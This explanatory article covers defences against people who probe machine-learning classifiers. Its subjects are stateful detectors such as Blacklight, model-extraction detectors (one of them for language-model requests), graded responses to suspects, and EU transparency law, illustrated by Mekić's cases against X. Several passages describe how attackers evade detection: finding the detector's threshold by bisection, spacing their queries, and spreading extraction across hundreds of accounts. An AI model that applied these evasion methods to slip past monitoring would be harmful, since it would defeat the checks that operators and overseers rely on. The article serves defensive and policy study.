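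Li and colleagues ran five attacks against four image classifiers, and Blacklight detected every attack. It detected four of them after 2 to 7 queries and the fifth, which changes its images more slowly, after 19 to 48. Where the researchers could give the median number of queries an attack needs when nothing interrupts it, Blacklight detected the attack within the first 1% of that number, except in one case at 1.3%.

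When the server refused every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. In the same comparison, between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded against the 2019 design, which flagged fewer than 2% of the attackers' queries because it started over after each detection.

The researchers preferred refusing queries to closing accounts, partly because attackers can replace accounts and partly because a mistaken refusal denies an honest user only one answer. They also considered an attacker who stops at each refusal and waits to continue until Blacklight empties its store, which it does regularly, for example once a day. With daily resets, the fastest attack would have taken 1,092 days.

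### A refusal is also an answer

With Blacklight, the operator must also keep secret how different two queries must be for the server to treat them as unrelated. Each refusal reveals something about this limit. Feng and colleagues showed that an attacker can find it by halving the range after each answer, as the sender did with the mail service's limit in the earlier example. He then keeps his queries just far enough apart to avoid a match, and if the server refuses one anyway, he replaces it with another variation. He does not need to know which defence the operator uses.

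They adapted six existing attacks in this way and tried each on 100 images per classifier. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against Blacklight.

| What the classifier sorts | Six unmodified attacks | Four adapted attacks using yes-or-no answers | Two adapted attacks using scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 0% | 81–98% | 93–99% |
| Larger photographs, 1,000 classes | 0% | 38–93% | 84–100% |
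| Faces of 307 people | 0% | 73–98% | 96–100% |

The successful yes-or-no attacks took between 145 and about 38,000 queries on average. Even in the most expensive cases, the defence added only about $18 to the attacker's bill at the prices commercial image services charged. A similar defence for malware classifiers kept a separate store for each account but did no better. Two of the yes-or-no attacks got past it every time, with fewer than 1,000 queries on average.

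Making Blacklight stricter helped little. When Feng and colleagues lowered the number of matching hashes needed for a refusal, Blacklight refused 0.9% of ordinary images, up from 0.2%, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time by spacing its queries further apart. Combining Blacklight with another defence of the same type did not stop the attacks either.

They also considered having the server return a random answer where it would have refused. An attacker might recognise the random answers by studying how they vary, and some would be the answer he wants. In an abuse detector that only accepts or blocks, random answers would let through half of the bad items that received them.

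An operator could instead block every near-copy as though the classifier had judged it bad. At first, the attacker would not know whether the classifier or the store had caused a block. He could find out by sending something plainly harmless twice, since only the store would cause the second copy to be blocked. An operator that shows no outcomes, as Apple planned, would not reveal this, but it would also have much less need to look for probers.

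### Honest people send near-copies too

The false-alarm rates so far come from collections of unrelated photographs. Even a 0.2% rate would be a problem for a large service. At that rate, the server would wrongly refuse 4.6 million of the 2.3 billion queries that Microsoft's cloud models handled each day in 2018.

Real users can also have good reasons to send many similar items. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tested Blacklight on fixed-camera stills, which share most of their background. The table shows how many of the 100 sequences of each kind each defence flagged when it protected a classifier of larger photographs. Each sequence contained 50 queries.

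| What the sequence contained | Blacklight, usual settings | Blacklight, retuned | Lee and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with varying noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Retuning Blacklight removed the false alarms, but it then missed more than half of the attacks. Lee and colleagues avoided this trade-off by adding a second check. Once their server has found at least 15 similar queries, it examines the classifier's confidence score for each one. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift as the attack progresses. In the camera stills, they varied without a pattern. The server applies a standard statistical test for whether earlier scores help predict later ones, and flags the sequence only if they do. The operator can use this check even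 if the sender sees only yes-or-no answers, because the server still has the scores.

The new defence also resisted two of the adapted attacks of 2023, which never succeeded within 50,000 queries on 20 images from each of two collections. This is limited evidence, because in the same experiment both attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on small photographs, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%. The versions in the 2026 test may have been less effective. Both attacks were also built to get past a defence that compares pictures, so the test does not show what would happen if an attacker tried to disguise the drift. Some honest users' queries could also drift, such as stills from a camera filming a street as it gets dark.

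A shared store also makes it harder to pick out probes based on popular items. Smitelli's 82 altered versions of one song would have stood out among the uploads from his own account. In a store that covered all of YouTube, they would have been mixed with copies from other people who had also trimmed the song, re-recorded it or played it in the background. Spam filters and photo services face the same problem with newsletters and popular pictures. An operator can ignore matches to items that many established accounts have sent, but an attacker could then base probes on one of those items.

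*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the successful attacks to judging a query by its similarity to one earlier query. Recent work supports its explanation of the successful attacks. Lee and colleagues found that small scattered changes could give a picture an almost entirely new fingerprint while leaving it looking much the same. Their method needs far less probing of the defence than the 2023 attacks, so hiding Blacklight's refusals would do less to stop it. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a yes-or-no attack that evaded Blacklight by varying its queries at random. In the same test, Blacklight detected one rival attack 95% of the time and the others every time.

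An attacker who screens items on a copy of the first stage may give the server even less to notice, because he submits only a few and they need not resemble each other. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their defence cannot detect attacks prepared entirely offline. A short attack may still be noticeable if its queries are alike. When Li and colleagues thinned their recorded attacks to ten queries each, Blacklight still detected at least 91% of the examples for three of the five attacks, but only 31% and 48% for the other two.

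### Recognising someone who samples widely

Searching for near-copies does not catch an attacker who trains a surrogate model on thousands of unrelated items. To catch this attacker, the operator has to judge whether an account's queries, taken together, differ from what honest users send.

*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes probers from honest users by measuring how hard their queries are for the classifier. During training, the operator saves 11 versions of the classifier, from the first round to the last. A picture is easy if an early version already gives it its final label, and hard if its label keeps changing until late in training. Most pictures that resemble the training data are easy, but people who copy a classifier usually lack such pictures and use others, most of which are hard. After an account has sent 100 queries, the server compares the account's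 mix of easy and hard pictures with the normal mix.

This detector caught all the simulated copiers of two classifiers and wrongly flagged about 0.02% of the simulated honest users. An older detector, PRADA, uses the distances between an account's queries. After 500 queries to one of the classifiers, it had caught more than 94% of the copiers who used artificial images but fewer than 5% of those who used ordinary photographs.

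The honest users in the main test were unusually easy to recognise because their pictures came from the same collection as the training data, while the copiers' ordinary photographs came from other collections. A real customer's pictures may differ from the training data as much as a copier's do.

A copier can also hide attack queries among ordinary ones. When 90% of an account's queries were normal pictures, the detector could no longer reliably catch two of the attacks on one classifier, though the copier has to send ten times as many queries this way. The copier could also spread the queries over many accounts and stop using each one before it reaches 100 queries. The simulated copiers sent 50,000 queries each, which would take 506 accounts at 99 queries per account, or about $51 at ten cents an account.

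*D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that compares an account's last 16 or 32 queries with the training data, class by class, and returns random labels if the difference is too large. In the first test, the honest queries were pictures from the same collection as the training data. In the second, they were pictures of the same kinds of things from another collection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of honest queries, the detector missed at most 4.8% of the copiers' queries in the first test and 5.8% in the second. PRADA missed between 18% and 100% across the two tests.

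At that threshold, though, one honest query in 20 would get a random label. An operator could choose a more lenient threshold, but would then miss more copiers. Mei and colleagues state that their method depends on honest queries resembling the training data more than a copier's do. That assumption is reasonable for a company that sells image labels and keeps its training pictures private, but doubtful for a spam filter, because its training data includes spam, which spammers have plenty of.

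### Sampling hidden in a crowd

If a copier spreads his queries over many accounts, the operator can look at the traffic from all of them together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tried this on requests to language models. Their detector converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares a batch of 1,500 new requests with earlier honest ones:

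difference = average similarity within the honest requests + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the new batch is like the honest requests, all three averages are about the same and the difference is close to zero. If the averages are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.55, the difference is 0.30. The operator sets the alarm level by comparing honest batches with each other, which requires no examples of attacks.

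Across 14 combinations of copiers and honest users, the detector flagged 0.3% of honest batches. The table shows how often it flagged batches containing a copier's requests.

| Copier's requests in a batch of 1,500 | Share of the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 59% |
| 150 | 10% | 94% |
| 375 | 25% | 100% |
| 1,500 | 100% | 100% |

Under its original rules, PRADA raised an alarm for 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of copiers, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. PRADA was designed for images, and this result suggests that operators cannot assume a detector will work on other kinds of content.

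The new detector needs a lot of traffic. In tests on five of the combinations, when the copier had sent 5% of the requests, the detector flagged 74% of batches of 1,500 requests but only 1.2% of batches of 100. On a large service, even a busy copier would send far less than 5% of all requests. The operator would first have to group accounts that might belong together, perhaps by payment card or internet address, and a careful attacker would try to give their accounts nothing in common.

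The detector also needs clean examples of honest traffic. When Liu and colleagues let copiers' requests make up 1% of the reference set, false alarms did not increase, but the detector caught only 31% of the batches in which 5% of requests came from copiers, down from 60%. When copiers' requests made up 5% of the reference set, the detector flagged 63% of honest batches, and at 10% it flagged 94%. An operator's reference set might already include requests from an attacker who had been sampling slowly for months.

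In another experiment, the copier chose requests that looked more like honest ones. The detection rate at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%. The researchers note that a more determined attacker might do better.

### How much to do about a suspect

A flagged batch probably means that somebody is sampling, but it does not identify the account. Even a detector that classifies individual users will mostly flag honest ones if probers are rare. Suppose 100 of a service's million users are probing, and its detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 0.3% of the others. It will flag about 3,000 honest users, or 30 for every prober.

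Closing all 3,100 accounts would be hard to justify. Giving them all false answers would harm the honest users among them, who would have no reason to suspect the answers were wrong. Refusing a single near-copy does much less harm, so it suits a detector with many false alarms, but it also reveals to the prober that the server detected the near-copy.

The operator could instead use the first flag only to choose whom to examine more closely. If a second check wrongly flagged 1% of honest users, and its errors were independent of the first check's, only about 30 honest users would fail both. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a photographer who uploads hundreds of similar pictures, or a researcher with unusual questions, may trigger both checks.

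## What hidden verdicts cost honest users, and what the law requires

A service that hides its detection results from attackers also hides its mistakes from the honest users they affect, who can get a mistake corrected only if they find out about it. Suppose a service mistakes a photographer for an attacker testing its detector. If it refuses his upload, he can ask why, but if it quietly shows his pictures to fewer people, he may just think they are unpopular.

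### What a hidden mistake costs

Hidden mistakes tend to last longer. Suppose a social network wrongly restricts 100 accounts a day. If it tells the owners and corrects each mistake within three days, about 300 accounts are wrongly restricted at any time. If it doesn't tell them and each restriction lasts 90 days, the number is 9,000, even though the classifier is equally accurate. The network also receives fewer complaints, so it learns less about where the classifier goes wrong.

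Attackers can discover a hidden restriction more easily than honest users can. An attacker can compare what appears on several accounts, as Citizen Lab did on WeChat, but most honest users have one account and no reason to run an experiment.

Delaying action harms other people. Riot can return ranking points to players who lost to a cheater, but a mail service cannot undo the theft of a password. False answers harm honest users whom the operator wrongly suspects, and in the earlier example these users outnumbered probers 30 to 1.

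### The duty to give reasons

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) contains the European Union's main rules on telling users about restrictions. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store what their users provide and include social networks. If a service restricts a user or their content because it considers the content illegal or against its terms, it must give the affected user a clear and specific statement of reasons. This covers removing or demoting a post, stopping payments, and suspending the service or the account. The Act's preamble explicitly mentions shadow banning.

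The Court of Amsterdam (2024) quoted the required contents in an early ruling on the duty. The statement must include:

- what the service did and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long
- the facts it relied on
- whether it used automated means to find the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term that it believes the content breaks, and why
- how the user can challenge the decision

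The statement must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and clear enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively. The list does not require the service to reveal a classifier's score, threshold or features.

The duty applies from the date of the restriction at the latest, according to *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, Prighter's online copy of part of the Act. It applies only if the service has the user's electronic contact details, and it does not cover "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The preamble connects this exception with deliberate manipulation of the service, such as by bots or fake accounts.

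The table shows how these rules appear to apply to a social network or photo service that uses the methods in earlier sections.

| What the operator does | When it owes the user a statement |
|---|---|
| Detects abuse but waits a week before closing the account | When it closes the account |
| Hides a post from everyone except its author | When it hides the post, unless the exception applies |
| Shows a post to half its usual audience because it breaks a rule | When it reduces the audience, unless the exception applies |
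| Reviews private photos and takes no action | Never |

An operator can therefore still delay its response but usually cannot keep it secret. Facebook's old practice of hiding phishing messages from everyone but the phisher would now depend on the exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content. Bulk advertising for a fake shop fits that exception well. A single message asking a friend for a password is deceptive but harder to call high-volume or commercial.

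Under this exception, the honest users most likely to miss out on a notice are those whom a filter has wrongly classed as spammers. An operator has to decide whether a message is deceptive commercial content before it knows whether it owes a notice. If a filter mistakes a charity's newsletter for a scam, the charity is entitled to an explanation, but the operator will believe that it isn't.

Article 20 of the Act also requires online platforms, other than small companies, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after they inform the user of a decision. They must reverse wrong decisions, and they cannot rely only on automated systems to handle complaints. Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, although its decisions are not binding. Email and private messaging services do not count as online platforms, so these rights do not cover most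 spam filters.

### What a notice tells a prober

If a service reliably tells users when it restricts their posts, an attacker no longer needs a second account to check whether others can see his post. When he gets no notice, he can infer that the post passed.

A notice can also reveal more than the outcome alone. If a social network closes an account after ten posts, a notice that identifies the post responsible gives an attacker up to 3.3 bits of extra information (log₂ 10). An honest user needs the same detail to know which post to defend.

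Telling a user which rule his post broke is less risky than telling him how the violation was detected. A scammer already knows he is running a scam, so he learns little from a notice that his post broke the rule against fraud. An honest user may not know what he is supposed to have done wrong, and the notice tells him what to dispute. The scammer would learn much more if the notice said that the network had flagged his web address or the age of his account.

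An appeal gives an attacker more information about the detection system. If a forger alters a harmless picture until the classifier flags it, then appeals and a reviewer restores the picture, he learns that the forgery fooled the classifier but not a person. Under Apple's planned human review, he would not have learned this.

Appeals are a slow way to probe, though, and each one draws a person's attention to the account. The Act also requires platforms, after a warning, to stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit plainly unfounded ones. This rule would do more to stop evaders than forgers, because a forger's pictures are harmless and his complaints would therefore be well founded.

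### How Danny Mekić found out about his restriction

On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, posted on X about criticism of an EU proposal to scan private chats for child sexual abuse. An automated system at X linked the post to child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account. X no longer suggested the account when people typed his name, included his posts in search results, or showed them in the timelines of people who did not follow him.

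X did not tell him. He found out two days later because other users could not find his account. He had more than 20,000 followers (Leerssen, 2024, *The DSA's first shadow banning case*), which must have made it more likely that someone would notice.

Mekić wrote to X on 13 and 15 October and received an automatic reply. X said it sent him an email on 14 November that described its systems in general terms and mentioned safeguards meant to protect journalists and researchers. X's lawyer told him which post was responsible on 12 January 2024, three months after the restriction and well after he had gone to court. By then, X had decided that the post broke no rules and had lifted the restriction.

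He represented himself in a small-claims procedure. X argued that Article 17 did not apply because the company had restricted an account rather than any specific information. The court replied that reducing an account's visibility also reduces the visibility of everything on it. It found that none of X's three messages met Article 17's requirements. The January 2024 letter came closest, but it omitted the extent of the restriction and how to challenge it.

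X also argued that requiring it to send such statements would be disproportionate. The court rejected this because X had offered no evidence, and added that the Act places extra duties on large platforms, so size could not be an excuse. Leerssen agreed that giving reasons can help spammers and other criminals get around moderation, but pointed out that Article 17 contains no general proportionality test. He considered the danger of too much transparency remote, since many platforms were not yet giving users the reasons they were owed.

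The ruling of 5 July 2024 did little to punish the secrecy itself. The court found that X had breached Article 17 but refused to formally declare that X had acted unlawfully, because Mekić now knew the reasons and had claimed no damage from the lack of notice. It also saw no need to order a new statement. The court awarded him $1.87, about six days of his subscription, for breach of contract, although Leerssen called the case the first award of damages under the Act. The court also ordered X to give Mekić an effective point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay.

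Mekić's kind of restriction was also relatively easy to prove, because anyone can search for an account and see that it is missing. Leerssen expected users to have much more trouble proving that a platform had moved their posts down in other people's feeds.

### The records behind the restriction

Mekić's other case against X had larger consequences. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ordered X to explain the automated decision. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, X also had to give him information about his "reputation scores", the labels on his account and the account's records in Guano, X's system for logging moderation actions. The penalty for not complying was €4,000 a day.

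X handed over the Guano records with large parts blacked out and appealed. It argued that the blacked-out parts were trade secrets about its moderation, spam filters and advertising, and that abusers could use them.

Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025), researchers at the University of Amsterdam, disputed this in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an opinion written for the appeal. They argued that the records show the results of moderation, not its logic, and that nobody was likely to reconstruct the logic from Mekić's data.

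Disclosing results while withholding the logic offers less protection than it seems to, because attackers reconstruct classifiers from results. The researchers' argument that disclosing Mekić's own data posed limited risk is stronger, because he had not designed his posts as tests and one person's history contains few useful comparisons. They also considered the risk from future requests limited, but an attacker who ran a hundred test accounts and requested the records of each would be in a better position than Mekić, especially if the records included scores.

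The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in Mekić's favour on 14 April 2026. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the unredacted records and considered X's objections section by section. A general risk of circumvention was not enough to justify withholding the records, and X could not show how letting Mekić see labels such as "not suitable for work" would help anyone get around its systems. The spam-filter labels were few and partly out of date.

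The court did let X withhold the exact times of automated actions and give only the day, because bots could exploit knowledge of how quickly its systems respond. This removes the kind of timing leak that Citizen Lab noticed on WeChat. Mekić loses very little, since he hardly needs to know the second at which X restricted him. The court also let X leave out employees' names.

In answers to questions from parliament, a Dutch junior justice minister described the ruling as an application of existing law to one set of facts (van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*). She also took it to show that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

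Public enforcement has been less forceful than Mekić's lawsuits. The Dutch consumer and markets regulator rejected his request to act against X in March 2025. According to Leerssen, the European Commission was already investigating in 2024 whether Facebook and Instagram gave proper reasons when they demoted political content. Users were still asking for explanations two years later. Waag Futurelab's *What's beyond the ban?* reports that lawyers for a group of Dutch organisations sent Meta a formal demand on 20 May 2026, after it blocked queer and feminist accounts. The lawyers wanted Meta to tell each organisation which rule it had supposedly broken and whether a person or a machine had made the decision.

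### Meta's search for a less harmful response

An operator can also reduce the harm from mistakes by choosing a milder response. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Response Optimization*, describe a system that Meta built to do this for scraping, the automated collection of other people's data. For each suspected account, it predicts how much scraping would follow each possible response, and how much that response would put off an honest user. It then adds the two together:

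total harm = predicted scraping + (weight × predicted loss of use)

In this simplified example, the figures for one account cover the following two weeks. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people can solve more easily than programs can.

| Response | Scraping requests | Active days lost | Total if a lost day counts as 500 requests | Total if it counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
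| Show a CAPTCHA | 300 | 0.1 | 350 | 310 |
| Disable the account | 0 | 3 | 1,500 | 300 |

The system shows a CAPTCHA under the higher weight and disables the account under the lower one. Meta sets a budget for the total harm to users and adjusts the weights to stay within it. The system also varies its choices somewhat to keep learning how well each response works.

In autumn 2023, Meta compared this system with its existing rules on about 1.1 million Instagram accounts and 990,000 Facebook accounts. The table gives averages over 14 days. Meta gave requests more weight if they returned more personal information.

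| | Instagram, old rules | Instagram, new system | Facebook, old rules | Facebook, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted scraping requests per account | 16,700 | 6,830 | 3,540 | 3,380 |
| Active days per account | 2.94 | 2.98 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Bug-report days per 1,000 accounts | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 |

Scraping fell by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no statistically significant harm on either measure of users' experience. The Instagram drop was large in good part because Instagram's old rules either disabled an account or did nothing. Facebook already had a milder option, and Meta had spent less time tuning the new system for Facebook.

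The evidence that honest users were not harmed is weaker. Meta tested only accounts that its classifiers had flagged with about 90% precision, so roughly one in ten belonged to an honest user. If each of those users had lost half an active day, the Instagram average would have fallen by only 0.05 days. Scrapers who stayed active because they got a CAPTCHA instead of a ban could have offset that drop. Bug reports on Instagram rose by 12%, but this may have been due to chance.

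Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that some honest "power users" look automated, but are too few for mistakes about them to affect the overall figures. A similar problem had already occurred on Instagram's mobile website, where Meta saw signs that the system was too harsh. After Meta added a separate measure of activity for the mobile site, active days there rose by 68% and scraping fell by 12%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

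Attackers can quickly learn to deal with a visible response. In one experiment, scraping fell by 15% when Meta added a warning that users had to acknowledge, but about a month later some scrapers were resuming almost immediately after seeing it. The system responded by reducing the share of accounts that got the warning from 13% to 4%, and scraping on Instagram continued to fall. The experiments did not compare hidden responses with visible ones.

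A challenge lets an honest user quickly correct a wrong verdict without writing to anyone or waiting for a reviewer, but only if the user can complete it. A bug in one Instagram challenge, which asked for photos of the user's face, left some people unable to get past it. The system stopped using that challenge after two days.

### Telling users without telling attackers too much

A service could compromise between full secrecy and full explanation by telling users about a restriction a week after imposing it. Like a delayed ban, this would slow an attacker's testing, though less if he had many accounts. A wrongly restricted user would not find out for a week. That delay might be acceptable for a minor limit on a post's audience, but not for a business that depends on its account. However, Article 17 does not appear to allow it, because the duty to explain a restriction begins no later than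 the restriction itself.

Giving reasons by category fits the Act better. A service could identify the post and the rule, and disclose its use of automation, without revealing the score or the features that led to the decision. But the explanation must be specific enough to give the user something to dispute. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar position on the GDPR in its *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment of February 2025. As Irion and colleagues summarise it, a company must explain how it reached the particular decision in terms a layperson can understand, but it doesn't have to disclose the mathematical formula.

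When the two sides disagree about what must stay secret, a judge or regulator can examine the material privately. The Court of Justice approved this in the same judgment, and the Amsterdam judges did it with the Guano records. Private review keeps the secret from attackers without letting the company alone decide whether its claim is valid. But the process took Mekić two and a half years, so it can settle what companies may withhold in general but is too slow to use for every disputed post.

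Independent auditors can examine a secret check on behalf of everyone it affects. The Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for an audit of their compliance at least once a year. Suppose an auditor reviews 1,000 randomly chosen restrictions and finds that 50 were wrong. The true error rate is probably about 4% to 6%, and the auditor can publish that figure without revealing how the classifier works. A random sample could still miss a small group. If one restricted account in 1,000 belongs to a journalist or researcher, the sample will contain about one of them, so the auditor would need to sample such groups separately. An audit also wouldn't tell someone like Mekić that his own restriction was a mistake.
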